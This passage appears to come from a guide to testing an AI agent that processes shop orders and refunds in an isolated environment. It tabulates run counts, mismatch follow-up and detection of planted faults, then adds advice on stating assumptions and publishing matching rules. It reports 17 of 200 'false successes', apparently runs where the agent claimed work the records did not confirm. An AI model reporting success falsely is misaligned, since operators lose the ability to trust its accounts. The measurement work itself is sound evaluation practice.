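| System and setting | Versions of the model, harness and tools; isolated copy with invented customers |
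| Tasks and runs | 200 different orders, one run each, no runs excluded |
| Boundary | Payment ledger, orders, customer records, support tickets and outgoing email |
| Mismatches before follow-up | 30, with the number of each kind |
| Mismatches after follow-up | 24 real failures, 6 instrument errors, none unresolved |
| False successes | 17 of 200 (8.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 20 of 20 loud plants found, 10 of 20 quiet plants |
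| Double refunds | None found; upper limit 1.5% with a perfect test, 3% if it finds half |

The limits for double refunds assume that the 200 runs are independent. The tester should state this assumption and explain how closely the planted mismatches resemble the failures the shop expects. Publishing the specification, the matching rules and the reason for reclassifying each mismatch helps others check the six instrument errors. If the tester changed a rule after seeing the results, readers need the counts under both versions.
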